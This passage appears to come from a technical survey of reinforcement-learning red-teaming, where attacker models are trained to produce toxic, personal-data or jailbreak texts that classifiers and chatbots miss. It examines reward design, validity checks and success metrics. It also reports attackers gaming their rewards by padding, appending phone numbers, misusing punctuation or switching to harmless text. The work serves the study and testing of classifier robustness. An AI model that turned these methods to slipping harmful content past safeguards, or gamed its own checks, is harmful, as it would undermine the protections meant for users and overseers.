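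These errors bias the preference model. The mislabelled replies are toxic ones that GPT-3.5-turbo couldn't recognise, and they enter the training pairs as the rejected replies. The preference model therefore learns to score hostility that GPT-3.5-turbo can detect above hostility that it can't, which is the wrong incentive for an attacker meant to find texts that classifiers miss. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the labeller limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and suggest using a stronger model such as GPT-4 or, ultimately, human experts.

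They also found that existing classifiers could still easily detect some replies labelled implicitly toxic, because their labelling instructions had defined implicit toxicity by the absence of openly offensive words. So they added the BAD classifier's score to the reward.

The average scores show what the preference model learned.

| Source of the texts | Average score | Share that annotators judged toxic |
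|---|---|---|
| Openly offensive tweets | −5.91 | Not measured |
| BAD dialogues | −3.36 | Not measured |
| Attacker after the warm start | 0.35 | 54% |
| Attacker given more supervised training on its top-ranked replies | 1.01 | 55% |
| Attacker after reinforcement learning | 2.47 | 59% |

The openly offensive tweets have the lowest average, as intended. But the warm-started attacker's replies, almost half of them harmless, scored well above two public sets that Wen and colleagues used as examples of toxic text. Style may explain some of this gap, since the model had trained on chatbot replies rather than tweets. Either way, the score does not measure toxicity. During reinforcement learning it rose by more than two points, while the toxic share rose by only five percentage points. A developer who watched only the score would have greatly overestimated how fast validity was improving.

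### Thresholds for a rewrite

When an attacker rewrites an existing text, its output can be compared with the original. Roth and colleagues used this to set five requirements, and a rewrite that fails any of them gets no reward.

| Requirement | What the program measures | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | The probability, according to a language-inference model, that the rewrite contradicts the original | Below 0.2 |
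| Similar meaning | The cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings | At least 0.8 |
| Acceptable sentence | The probability, according to a grammar model, that the sentence is acceptable | At least 0.5 |
| Similar length | The difference in length | At most 30 characters |
| No added contrast phrase | The beginning and end of the rewrite | No phrase such as "however", unless the original has it there |

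An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

The last two are the rules that Roth and colleagues added during the project. They also published a list of the attacker's behaviours during training, with examples. Some were legitimate changes, such as swapping synonyms or reordering phrases. In others, the attacker

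- contradicted the original;
- cut off the end of the sentence, or reduced it to two words;
- padded it to the maximum length with repetitions of "and";
- repeated a phrase, or appended a telephone number;
- ignored grammar, or put part of the sentence into French;
- replaced letters with unusual characters.

The two added requirements target only the very short sentences and the contrast phrases. Roth and colleagues allowed the rest, as long as a rewrite met the other conditions.

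In their examples, the length limit blocks one invalid rewrite and allows two others. The original film review was 95 characters long. Cutting off its verdict removes 43 characters, which exceeds the limit. The padded version adds only 24 characters and the one with the telephone number adds 26, so both are within the limit. The other checks would have to catch these two, but adding a telephone number to the end of a sentence leaves its meaning much the same and contradicts nothing.

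Some of the successes the paper shows are questionable too. One original sentence reported that net sales had fallen to 49.8 million euros from 59.9 million. In several rewrites that met all the requirements, the attacker changed "decreased" to "limited", which is a fair test of a sentiment classifier. But it also shortened the earlier figure to "EUR 59", so the sentence literally reports an enormous increase.

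A similar problem appears in the test on classifiers that sort questions by the kind of answer they need. The attacker changed a question about where one finds a certain college into one about how one finds it. The original asks for a place and the rewrite asks for a method, so the correct label has changed, although Roth and colleagues present the two as close in meaning. Embedding similarity is poor at catching this change because only one word differs, and that word decides the label. The contradiction check doesn't help either, since two questions can't contradict each other in the ordinary sense.

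The checks used small models, between 47 and 134 megabytes, to save memory and time. Roth and colleagues expect larger models to do better. Larger models might catch the shortened sales figure, but the two questions about the college are similar, so a better similarity model would still rate them that way.

The attacker also learned phrases that affect the classifier across many examples, and reused them in its rewrites. Each rewrite can still pass every check, because the checks compare it only with its original. A developer would then have many successful attacks that expose the same few weaknesses.

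### Penalties for gibberish

Fluency penalties check only whether the text reads like language. They matter most when another part of the reward pushes the attacker towards unusual text.

Hong and colleagues gave their attacker such a push. To stop it from repeating a few successful prompts, they rewarded novelty and added an entropy bonus, which rises as the attacker's choices become more random. The bonus works against the KL penalty. If $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, $\lambda$ the weight of the entropy bonus and $R$ the sum of all the other rewards, the best possible attacker writes a text $x$ with probability

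$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_{ref}(x)^{\frac{\beta}{\beta+\lambda}}\; e^{\frac{R(x)}{\beta+\lambda}}$$

The exponent on the reference model's probability is 1 without the entropy bonus, and one half with it if the two weights are equal. At one half, a garbled text that is 10,000 times less likely than a normal one under the reference model becomes only 100 times less likely, before the other rewards have any effect. The bonus weakens the protection against gibberish, which gives developers a reason to penalise gibberish directly.

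Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *GenBreak*, adopted this penalty for an attacker that writes prompts for image generators. A publicly available classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is gibberish, and the penalty is that probability:

$$R_{gibberish}(s) = -P(s \text{ is gibberish})$$

It is meant to catch repeated fragments, broken grammar and random combinations of words.

After long training, their attacker began to misuse punctuation to make its prompts look more varied, and the gibberish classifier didn't flag the result. This probably happened because one of the diversity rewards measures how many short sequences of words a prompt shares with recent ones, and extra punctuation breaks up these sequences without adding new content.

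Wang and colleagues responded with fixed rules. A prompt that breaks any of them receives a penalty of −1:

- it may contain only letters, digits, spaces and standard punctuation;
- it may not have two punctuation marks in a row;
- it must contain at least one word, and the number of punctuation marks, not counting commas, may not exceed 30% of the number of words.

They report that this prevented the misuse but acknowledge that simple rules can't capture every use of punctuation. Because commas are exempt, a prompt with a comma after every word complies with all three rules. Like Roth and colleagues' length limit, the rules target a failure the researchers had already seen.

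A fluency penalty can also lower the reward for a valid attack. CITA's final stage disguises selected characters, which reduced annotators' naturalness ratings from 4.20 to 3.59 out of 5, but they still rated harmfulness at 3.97. People on Chinese social media write in such disguised forms, so these texts are realistic tests even though they are less fluent. If Kang and colleagues had trained their rewriting models with a fluency penalty, it would have discouraged the changes this stage was supposed to test.

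### Checking that required content is present

In some tests, the developer can specify exactly what a valid attack must contain. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker to get personal information past a detector, they prescribed the personal data each attack had to include and gave no reward to an attack that omitted it, however well it evaded the detector. Otherwise, the attacker could earn a reward by leaving the data out, because the detector would correctly find nothing.

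Checking for the data seems easier than checking for toxicity, because the developer already knows what to look for. But the attacker has an incentive to write the data in an altered form, which a search for the exact characters would miss. A verifier that accepts altered forms may also accept text that doesn't contain the data.

Such mistakes matter most when attacks that include the data rarely evade the detector. Suppose an attack without the data has a 10% chance of passing the verifier. If it passes, it earns nearly the full reward, because there is nothing to detect. An attack that includes the data earns a reward only if it evades the detector. If that happens less than about 10% of the time, the attacker does better on average by leaving the data out. If the verifier makes this mistake only 2% of the time, the break-even point drops to about 2%.

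Such errors would also affect the attacker's reward often. Suppose it writes twelve attacks for one goal and leaves the data out of all of them. If the errors were independent, the chance that the verifier wrongly credited at least one would be 72% at an error rate of 10% and 22% at a rate of 2%. Because GRPO compares the attacks with each other, a single false success would receive a large positive advantage. The errors are unlikely to be independent, however, since an attacker can learn which omissions the verifier misses. The error rate measured before training may therefore be lower than the rate during training.

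Checking whether an output contains the required content works only if that content is what makes the attack valid. A specific account number is either in a text or not, even if it is disguised. Padmakumar and colleagues' malware detector, by contrast, checked for any code, and their attacker learned to obtain harmless scripts. Insults and malware have no such item to check for, so a judge has to assess the whole text.

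### What a KL penalty guarantees

Almost all these systems also use a KL penalty, and researchers give different reasons for it. Roth and colleagues wanted to keep their attacker coherent and good at paraphrasing. Hong and colleagues describe it as common practice for avoiding gibberish. Wen and colleagues used it against over-optimisation, in which the attacker raises the preference model's score by exploiting that model's errors. The penalty measures only how far the attacker has moved from the reference model, so whether it protects validity depends on what the reference model writes.

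A short calculation shows how little it may protect. Suppose that a fraction $h$ of the reference model's texts are harmless. An attacker could stop writing toxic texts and otherwise choose among the harmless ones exactly as the reference model does. Each harmless text would then be $1/h$ times as likely as before, and the divergence would be

$$D_{KL} = \ln\frac{1}{h}$$

In Wen and colleagues' system, 46% of the warm-started model's replies were harmless, so giving up toxicity completely would produce a divergence of 0.78 from that model. With their weight of 0.1, the penalty would be 0.08, whereas the BAD classifier's score can change the reward by up to 5.

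Gibberish incurs a much larger penalty. If the reference model writes it once in a million replies, an attacker that wrote nothing else would have a divergence of at least 13.8, and the penalty would be about 1.4. So the penalty strongly discourages text that the reference model almost never writes, but barely discourages a shift between kinds of text that it writes often. Even for gibberish, a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh the penalty.

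Increasing the penalty's weight doesn't solve the problem. When Wen and colleagues increased it, the share of toxic replies fell because the attacker stayed closer to a model that wrote harmless replies almost half the time. Hong and colleagues report that a heavier penalty makes the attacker's prompts more varied but much less effective, since the reference model may be poor at the task.

Roth and colleagues used a much more suitable reference model, the paraphrasing model whose sampled rewrites had all kept their labels. Staying close to it should have protected the label, yet after training the share of rewrites that kept their labels fell to 59%. How they calculated the penalty may be part of the reason. They divided each text's log-probability by its length so that longer texts wouldn't incur larger penalties. Suppose the paraphrasing model changed the label once in 100 rewrites. An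 attacker that always changed it would have a divergence of at least 4.6. For a rewrite of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), dividing by the length reduces this to 0.23, and their weight of 0.4 brings the penalty to about 0.09, whereas the reward for fooling the classifier went up to 10.

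## How the evasion and validity rewards are combined

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each output, so developers must combine the evasion and validity rewards. How they combine them determines whether a harmless text that the classifier accepts earns more than a harmful text that it catches. Kang and colleagues add the two rewards. Roth and colleagues give no reward to an output that fails a validity check, and *CHASE* multiplies two scores. A fourth option is to set a minimum level of validity and adjust the weight on validity until the attacker reaches that minimum.

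A hypothetical group of four outputs shows how the rules differ. As in CITA, the evasion reward is 1 if the classifier accepts the text and −1 if it catches it, and the quality reward runs from 0 to 1.

| Output | Evasion reward | Quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: harmless and accepted | 1 | 0 |
| B: valid and caught | −1 | 1 |
| C: valid and accepted | 1 | 1 |
| D: worthless and caught, such as a string of swear words | −1 | 0 |

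Only C is a successful attack. The next table gives the combined reward under several rules, with the GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion reward alone | 1 (+1) | −1 (−1) | 1 (+1) | −1 (−1) |
| Sum with equal weights | 1 (+0.45) | 0 (−0.45) | 2 (+1.34) | −1 (−1.34) |
| Sum with triple weight on validity | 1 (−0.28) | 2 (+0.28) | 4 (+1.39) | −1 (−1.39) |
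| Gate or product | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+1.73) | 0 (−0.58) |

If the attacker is rewarded only for evasion, training reinforces harmless text as strongly as a successful attack. Adding a validity reward with equal weight favours the successful attack but still reinforces the harmless text.

### Weighted sums

CITA's reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_e\, r_{eva} + w_v\, r_{qual}$$

Output A earns $w_e$ and output B earns $w_v - w_e$, so B ranks above A only if

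$$w_v > 2 w_e$$

The factor of two appears because the evasion reward spans two points, from −1 to 1, and the quality reward spans one. In this group, the average reward is $w_v/2$, so the same threshold determines whether training reinforces A.

B has the highest possible quality grade in this example. A caught reply with a grade of 4 earns a quality reward of 0.75, so it outranks the harmless text only if the validity weight is more than 2.7 times the evasion weight. For an openly hostile reply with a grade of 2, the validity weight must be more than eight times the evasion weight.

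Kang and colleagues write that an appendix gives their two weights, but none does, so readers can't tell whether CITA's reward ranks B above A.

Even an equal-weight sum doesn't have to lead to harmless text, because C earns the most under any positive weights. What matters is how often the attacker can produce it. Suppose its harmful replies have quality $q$ and the classifier accepts a fraction $p$ of them. Their average reward is $w_e(2p-1) + w_v q$, compared with $w_e$ for a harmless reply that always passes. Writing harmful replies pays better if

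$$p > 1 - \frac{w_v}{w_e}\cdot\frac{q}{2}$$

With equal weights, toxic replies score higher than harmless text only if the classifier accepts more than 50% of them at the highest quality grade, or more than 62.5% at a grade of 4. After the warm start, CITA's seven held-out detectors missed an average of 59.5% of the toxic replies. If the training detector missed a similar share, an equal-weight sum would have put the attacker close to break-even. A good warm start therefore makes a weighted sum safer, because an attacker that already evades the classifier has less to gain from switching to harmless text.

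Wen and colleagues also use a sum, with the preference model's score as the validity reward:

$$R' = R_\theta(x, y) - \alpha\, P(\text{toxic} \mid x, y)$$

With $\alpha$ at 5, a reply that the classifier is certain is toxic needs a preference score 5 points higher to earn the same reward as one it is certain is harmless. That is a large gap, since the attacker's average preference score rose by only about two points during reinforcement learning. The preference score has no fixed range, so an $\alpha$ of 5 doesn't mean that evasion counts five times as much as validity. If the preference model's scores were all twice as large, the same $\alpha$ would give the classifier half as much influence.

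### Gates

A gate sets the reward to zero if an output fails a validity check:

$$R = \delta(y)\, r_{eva}(y)$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 if the output passes every check and 0 otherwise. If a text the classifier catches scores 0 rather than −1, a gate gives the four outputs rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0, and training reinforces only C.

The change from −1 to 0 is essential. With CITA's original evasion reward, a gate would give 0, −1, 1 and 0. The valid text that the classifier caught would then score lower than both the harmless text and the worthless text, so training would discourage the attacker from attempting valid attacks. Roth and colleagues avoid this because their reward can't fall below zero.

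The evasion part of their reward is graded, so a valid text that narrowly fails to evade the classifier can also score higher than an invalid text. This isn't possible with a gate whose evasion reward is based only on the classifier's label.

Liu and colleagues use one gate for attacks that omit the required personal data and another for successes that don't match the goal. In their example of the second, an attack is meant to obtain a cake recipe, but the chatbot instead reveals someone's email address and telephone number. This may be a serious failure by the chatbot, but the scorer should not reward it because the attack didn't achieve its goal. An attack that omits the required data stays in its group, unlike one whose scoring failed, so it gets a negative advantage if others in the group did better.

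A gate depends heavily on where its developers set the thresholds. Under Roth and colleagues' rules, a rewrite with a similarity of 0.79 earns nothing, while one with 0.80 can earn the full reward. Increasing the similarity doesn't increase the attacker's reward unless it crosses the threshold. Using several checks can also reject many good outputs. If each of five checks wrongly failed 5% of valid rewrites, independently of the others, about 23% of valid rewrites would earn nothing. Such errors matter less with a sum, because C would still earn the evasion reward if the judge mistook it for a harmless text.

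If the judge makes the opposite error and mistakes A for a valid attack, A earns the same reward as C under either a sum or a gate.

### Products

In *CHASE*, the reward for an attacker that rewrites harmful requests is

$$R = S_{bypass} \times I_{intent}, \qquad S_{bypass} = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}$$

The value of $r$ is 1 if the chatbot refuses and 0 if it doesn't. The scores $s$ and $c$ measure how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1. For $I_{intent}$, a separate judge compares the chatbot's answer with the original request and scores how fully it meets that request. On 100 examples, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the average of three human raters' scores.

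Suppose an answer scores 0.8 for specificity and 0.6 for convincingness, which makes $S_{bypass}$ 0.7. If the answer closely matches the original request and has an intent score of 0.9, the reward is 0.63. If the attacker has changed the subject and the intent score is 0.1, the reward is 0.07. Averaging $S_{bypass}$ and the intent score instead would give rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, so the off-target answer would still get half the reward of the on-target one.

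Multiplying the evasion and validity rewards is the same as using a gate when both are either 0 or 1. With intermediate scores, improving one reward raises the product more when the other is already high, so the attacker has to improve both.

*CHASE* argues that adding the scores instead of multiplying them would encourage the attacker to remove the harmful content from a request, because the chatbot would then have no reason to refuse. The arithmetic supports this, but the main results don't include an attacker trained with a sum. They show that the *CHASE* attacker's successes were more convincing and specific than those of two existing methods, although those methods succeeded more often. *CHASE* attributes this difference to multiplying the scores, but the two methods also differ from *CHASE* in many other ways.

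A product also requires scores with a meaningful zero, which Wen and colleagues' preference scores lack. Adding a large constant to all of them would not change the ranking of outputs under a sum, but under a product it would greatly shrink their relative differences and so reduce their influence. Negative scores are a worse problem, because a higher evasion score would then lower the reward. A developer would have to convert the preference scores to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, before multiplying them by the evasion scores.

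Some systems use products and sums together. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained attackers against chatbots, with a language model grading each answer from 0 to 10 on three properties: how well it matches the goal ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$). The reward for the answer is

$$R_{answer} = \frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

The reward multiplies relevance by a sum of harm and detail. An irrelevant answer therefore earns nothing, however harmful it is. But a relevant, detailed and completely harmless answer can earn 0.5 out of 1, because detail can make up for missing harm.

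A second reward, with half the weight, grades the attacker's prompt in a similar way. It is the grade for faithfulness to the goal, multiplied by the sum of the grades for following the assigned strategy and for fluency. Fixed rules set this reward to zero if the prompt contains features such as code blocks or numbered lists, which suggest that the attacker has started answering the harmful request itself. Because Bullwinkel and colleagues add the two rewards, such a prompt can still earn the reward for the chatbot's answer.

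### When no output in a group succeeds

A gate has a disadvantage when a group contains no successful attack. If we remove C from the example, the remaining three outputs all get zero reward, so the attacker learns nothing from the group.

An equal-weight sum gives these outputs rewards of 1, 0 and −1, with advantages of about +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the attacker learns to write harmless text. Tripling the validity weight changes the advantages to +0.27, +1.07 and −1.34, so most of the reinforcement goes to the valid text that the classifier caught. Training stops reinforcing the harmless text in this group only when the validity weight is at least four times the evasion weight.

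How much a gate costs depends on how often the attacker succeeds. If a fraction $j$ of all outputs are both valid and accepted, and outcomes are independent, the chance that a group of $G$ outputs contains no success is

$$(1-j)^G$$

After CITA's warm start, the attacker wrote toxic replies to 53% of the test contexts, and the detectors missed 59.5% of those replies on average. That makes $j$ about 32%, so only 5% of groups of eight would contain no success. Against DeepSeek-R1, one of the stricter detectors, $j$ would be about 18%, and 20% of groups would contain no success. The true shares of groups without a success would probably be higher, because successes tend to cluster on easier contexts. Even so, a gate would probably have been workable for CITA. By comparison, an attacker with a 1% success rate would have no success in 92% of groups.

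Roth and colleagues face the same problem without GRPO. Their method sets a text's expected reward from 48 earlier rewrites. If none of those earned a reward, the expected reward is zero, so another failure doesn't help the attacker learn to fool the classifier, and only the KL penalty still has an effect.

*CHASE* reports a similar difficulty in training its defender, the chatbot that the attacker tries to fool. The defender earns zero for complying with a harmful request and at least 0.55 for refusing. At first it complied with all of the attacker's successful rewrites, so most groups had nearly equal rewards. GRPO still raised its refusal rate on these rewrites to 48%. To raise the rate further, the researchers used supervised training on the defender's best refusals, or on refusals written by another language model where the defender had produced none. The same method could help an attacker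 that rarely succeeds.

Bullwinkel and colleagues include additional rewards partly because attacks may rarely succeed early in training. One of their attackers, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, initially succeeded 0% of the time on one set of harmful goals. It often recognised the task as adversarial and censored itself. A reward for staying committed to the task in its reasoning gave it something to learn from before its attacks worked, and its success rate reached 79%. They didn't train this attacker without the additional reward, so it is unclear how much it contributed.

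Developers can also keep the validity gate but give partial credit for valid attacks that fail. Suppose an invalid output earns 0, a valid one that the classifier catches earns 0.3, and a successful attack earns 1. In the group without C, the advantages would then be about −0.71 for A, +1.41 for B and −0.71 for D. This would teach the attacker to write valid text without reinforcing harmless text, and C would still earn the most whenever it appeared.

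### Normalising each reward separately

The weights in a sum don't fully determine how much influence each reward has. GRPO compares the total rewards of outputs within a group, so a reward that varies widely can outweigh one that varies little. Suppose half the replies in a group pass the classifier, and their quality grades are evenly split between 3 and 4. The evasion rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the quality rewards have one of 0.125, so even with equal weights, the evasion reward has eight times the spread.

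Bullwinkel and colleagues address this with group reward-decoupled policy optimisation (GDPO), a method that another team had published earlier in 2026. GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

$$z_{c,i} = \frac{r_{c,i} - \mu_c}{\sigma_c + \epsilon}, \qquad A_i = \text{norm}\Big(\sum_c w_c\, z_{c,i}\Big)$$

Here $r_{c,i}$ is reward $c$ for output $i$, and $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are that reward's mean and standard deviation in the group. The final step, written as "norm", rescales the totals across the whole training batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

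In the four-output example, the normalised evasion rewards are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the normalised quality rewards are −1, 1, 1 and −1. With equal weights, the totals are 0, 0, 2 and −2. Harmless text that the classifier accepts now ties with valid text that it catches. The valid text ranks higher once the validity weight exceeds the evasion weight, whereas previously it had to exceed twice the evasion weight.

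The difference can be greater when few outputs pass. Suppose that in a group of eight, one harmless reply passes and the classifier catches seven valid replies, each graded 4. Under an equal-weight sum, the harmless reply earns 1 and the others earn −0.25 each, so the harmless reply's advantage is about +2.65. With separate normalisation, its high evasion reward and low reward for quality cancel exactly, and the group has no effect on the attacker. Weighting validity slightly more would then make training discourage the harmless reply.

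Separate normalisation can also magnify errors by the judge. If seven replies have a grade of 4 and the judge mistakenly gives the eighth a 3, the eighth gets a normalised quality reward of −2.65. A mistaken grade of 1 would give the same result, because normalisation removes the size of the original difference. Liu and colleagues add 0.1 to the standard deviation, which would reduce this effect for small differences.

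Bullwinkel and colleagues tested GDPO while training an attacker and a defender in alternation. They ran the training three times with GDPO and three times with an ordinary weighted sum, then attacked the resulting defenders. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded 21.8% of the time with GDPO and 30.4% with the weighted sum. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rates were 4.9% and 5.9%. They consider GDPO especially important for safety, but the weighted-sum results on WildJailbreak had a standard deviation of 14.9 points across the three runs, so that difference could be due to chance.

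The test also gives only indirect evidence about attackers. Each of the defender's training tasks used a single reward, either for safety or for helpfulness, so the defender never had to balance two rewards within a group. If separate normalisation helped balance two rewards, it probably improved the attacker, which in turn gave the defender better practice.

### A constraint with an adjustable penalty

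Under the fourth rule, the developer chooses a minimum level of validity instead of a fixed weight. The attacker then maximises evasion subject to that minimum:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r_{eva}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_{qual}] \ge \tau$$

The standard way to solve such a problem is to train on a weighted sum and adjust the weight $\lambda$ after each update:

$$R = r_{eva} + \lambda\, r_{qual}, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\tau - \bar r_{qual})\big)$$

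The weight on validity rises when $\bar r_{qual}$, the average quality reward of the latest outputs, is below the target $\tau$. It falls when $\bar r_{qual}$ is above $\tau$, so evasion counts for relatively more. The parameter $\eta$ sets how quickly the weight changes.

In the four-output example, the average quality is 0.5. With a target of 0.8, a step size of 0.1 and an initial weight of 1, the weight rises by 0.03 per update. If quality didn't change, the weight would pass 2 after 34 updates, and valid text that the classifier caught would then rank above harmless text that it accepted. If the attacker produced only harmless text, the weight would rise faster, by 0.08 per update.

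None of the systems compared in this section uses this rule, so its advantages here are theoretical. A target for average quality is easier to interpret than a weight, and the developer doesn't need to know in advance how hard the classifier is to fool. Unlike a gate, the rule also gives the attacker something to learn from when no attack succeeds.

But the constraint applies only to the average. With a target of 0.8, the attacker could write excellent attacks for 80% of the contexts and harmless text for the rest. Harmless text would raise its reward most in the contexts where the classifier is hardest to fool, so the developer would learn least about the classifier there. As the weight rises, exploiting the quality judge's mistakes also earns the attacker more reward. And if the attacker can't reach the target, the weight keeps growing until the evasion reward has almost no influence.

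## How attack success is counted when some outputs are invalid

After training an attacker, researchers generate a batch of texts with it and report how often it succeeded. Some of the texts are invalid, and the reported rate depends on whether these are counted as successes, counted as failures or excluded.

### Three rates from the same texts

Suppose an attacker writes $N$ texts, of which $V$ are valid. The classifier accepts $M$ of the valid texts and $H$ of the invalid ones. Researchers can then calculate three rates:

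$$\text{acceptance rate} = \frac{M+H}{N} \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{M}{V} \qquad \text{joint success rate} = \frac{M}{N}$$

The acceptance rate is the share of all texts that the classifier accepts. The attack success rate (ASR), as Kang and colleagues define it for CITA, is the share of valid texts that the classifier accepts. The joint success rate is the share of all texts that are both valid and accepted, which equals the valid share, $V/N$, times the ASR.

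The table compares three made-up attackers that write 100 texts each. The classifier accepts every harmless text.

| | Attacker A | Attacker B | Attacker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts, all accepted | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Valid texts | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Valid texts accepted | 15 | 48 | 48 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 68% | 98% |
| ASR | 75% | 60% | 96% |
| Joint success rate | 15% | 48% | 48% |

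A has a higher acceptance rate than B because it writes more harmless text. An attacker that wrote only polite remarks would have an acceptance rate of 100%. The ASR excludes harmless texts, so they don't raise A's score. A still ranks above B on ASR, though, and its score doesn't reflect that four in five of its texts were useless. B ranks well ahead on the joint success rate because it found 48 real misses and A found 15.

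B and C have the same joint success rate for different reasons. B usually writes harmful text, and the classifier catches 40% of it. C writes harmless text half the time, but the classifier catches almost none of its harmful text, so C has found the more serious weakness. Readers need the valid share or the ASR, as well as the joint success rate, to tell such attackers apart.

The most useful rate also depends on the purpose of the test. The ASR estimates how well a classifier detects harmful text of a certain kind. A developer who wants to collect misses needs the joint success rate, which shows how many texts the attacker must write to produce them. Someone must then separate the misses from the harmless texts that passed, which means finding 15 misses among 95 accepted texts for A and 48 among 68 for B.

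In CITA, reinforcement learning raised the average ASR from 59.5% to 68.4%. The joint success rate rose much more, from about 32% to 53%, because the attacker also wrote toxic replies to more of the test contexts. The two ASR figures are therefore harder to compare, since the first covers replies to 725 contexts and the second covers replies to 1,055. If the replies to the additional contexts happen to be harder to detect, the ASR would rise even if the attacker had become no better at disguising toxicity. Comparing only the contexts that drew a toxic reply both before and after reinforcement learning would remove this effect, but Kang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

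### Partial credit for similarity

These rates treat every text as either valid or invalid. For attackers that rewrite existing texts, *BODEGA*, a framework for testing misinformation classifiers, gives partial credit instead. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) defines its score for an original text $x$ and a rewrite $x'$ as

$$\text{BODEGA}(x, x') = \text{Con}(x, x') \times \text{Sem}(x, x') \times \text{Char}(x, x')$$

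Con is 1 if the classifier changes its decision and 0 if it doesn't. Sem measures similarity of meaning, and Char measures how few characters have changed, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A rewrite that changes the decision, with a Sem of 0.7 and a Char of 0.9, scores 1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. One that doesn't change the decision scores 0, however similar it is to the original. The overall result is the average over all attacked texts, including the failures, so it resembles a joint success rate with partial credit for validity.

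In *Know Thine Enemy*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) used this score to evaluate XARELLO, an attacker that replaces words or parts of words until a classifier changes its decision. XARELLO trains against one classifier and learns which replacements are most likely to work on it. The table shows the results for a classifier that detects propaganda. BERT-ATTACK replaces words in a similar way without learning from earlier attacks, and DeepWordBug changes individual characters.

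| Attack | Decisions changed | Meaning score | Character score | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 36.3% | 0.794 | 0.962 | 0.278 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 69.7% | 0.678 | 0.902 | 0.429 |
| XARELLO before training | 76.9% | 0.562 | 0.772 | 0.360 |
| XARELLO after training | 96.2% | 0.606 | 0.834 | 0.512 |

Before training, XARELLO changed more decisions than BERT-ATTACK, but its BODEGA score was lower because it altered the texts more. DeepWordBug altered the texts least but had the lowest score because it seldom succeeded. The meaning and character scores in the table are averages over successful rewrites only.

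Across four tasks, the trained XARELLO had a higher average BODEGA score than BERT-ATTACK against each of three classifiers. It did worse on long news articles, where it often failed to find enough replacements to change the classifier's decision. Against the same type of classifier as in the table, it scored 0.341 on these articles, compared with 0.601 for BERT-ATTACK.

Very different attackers can get the same BODEGA score. An attacker could score 0.5 by fooling the classifier on half the texts with almost invisible changes, or on every text with heavy ones. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), which also uses BODEGA, points out that the score's three parts can be read separately for this reason.

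Similarity scores are an imperfect substitute for checking validity. A complete paraphrase may keep the meaning but get a low character-similarity score, and similarity scores may stay high when a one-word change reverses the true label.

Przybyła and colleagues examined 67 of XARELLO's successful rewrites of propaganda and found many non-words, such as "vassations" for "vocations". Readers may overlook some of these, but others make the sentence ungrammatical. XARELLO also tended to replace emotionally charged phrases with bland ones, such as "that type of injustice" with "work". This may be a bigger problem than the grammar, because emotive wording can be what makes a sentence propaganda. If XARELLO has removed it, the classifier may be right to change its decision. The researchers did not report how many of the 67 rewrites were still propaganda.

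The figures in the table come from a test that included credible texts as well as propaganda. Any change in the classifier's decision counts as a success, even if the original decision was wrong and the new one is right. Przybyła and colleagues also ran a test limited to propaganda and other non-credible texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, which comes closer to measuring missed misinformation. They report similar results overall, with somewhat more successful attacks.

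### The number of attempts

An attacker that gets many attempts at each text succeeds on more texts. Roth and colleagues report an 85.5% success rate for film reviews, counting a review as a success if any of its 48 rewrites worked. (This figure is from the results tables, but a sentence in the paper's text gives 61.9%.) On average, 19.6 of the 48 rewrites worked, or about 41%.

If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

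$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With 48 attempts, this reaches 85.5% when $p$ is about 4%, so an attacker a tenth as effective on each attempt could reach the same success rate. If the attempts were independent, Roth and colleagues' attacker, at 41% per attempt, would almost never fail all 48, but it failed all 48 on about one review in seven. Attempts on the same review evidently tend to succeed or fail together, because some reviews are much easier to attack than others.

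The number of attempts can also hide how much training helped. Roth and colleagues' results for one of their question classifiers show this.

| Model | Questions with at least one success | Average successes in 48 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing model before training | 42.2% | 1.9 | 4% |
| Trained attacker | 95.8% | 26.6 | 55% |

Training raised the success rate per attempt about fourteenfold, but the share of questions with at least one success only a little more than doubled. That share couldn't have risen much more, because it was close to 100% after training.

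Many of the successes for one text may be nearly identical rewrites. Roth and colleagues found that beam search, the decoding method used for the 85.5% result, produced rewrites that differed only slightly. The eight attacker candidates they print for one negative review all end with "but there is something" or a cut-off version of it. If several such rewrites fool the classifier, they have probably exposed the same weakness.

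In an extreme case, an attacker's whole success rate comes from one successful prompt repeated with small changes. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes attackers trained to write prompts that draw toxic replies from chatbots. One attacker, trained with a standard form of reinforcement learning, succeeded with 98% of its 1,024 prompts against the small chatbot it had trained on, but the prompts were almost identical. When tested on ten other chatbots, they succeeded 91% of the time on one and never on the other nine.

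Their own method trains the attacker to write each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, so it keeps many successful prompts instead of settling on one. They then trained a fresh copy of the attacker on the best prompts. This attacker succeeded less often on the original chatbot, at 85%, but its success rates on the other ten ranged from 23% to 77%. A developer looking for a range of faults would still prefer this attacker.

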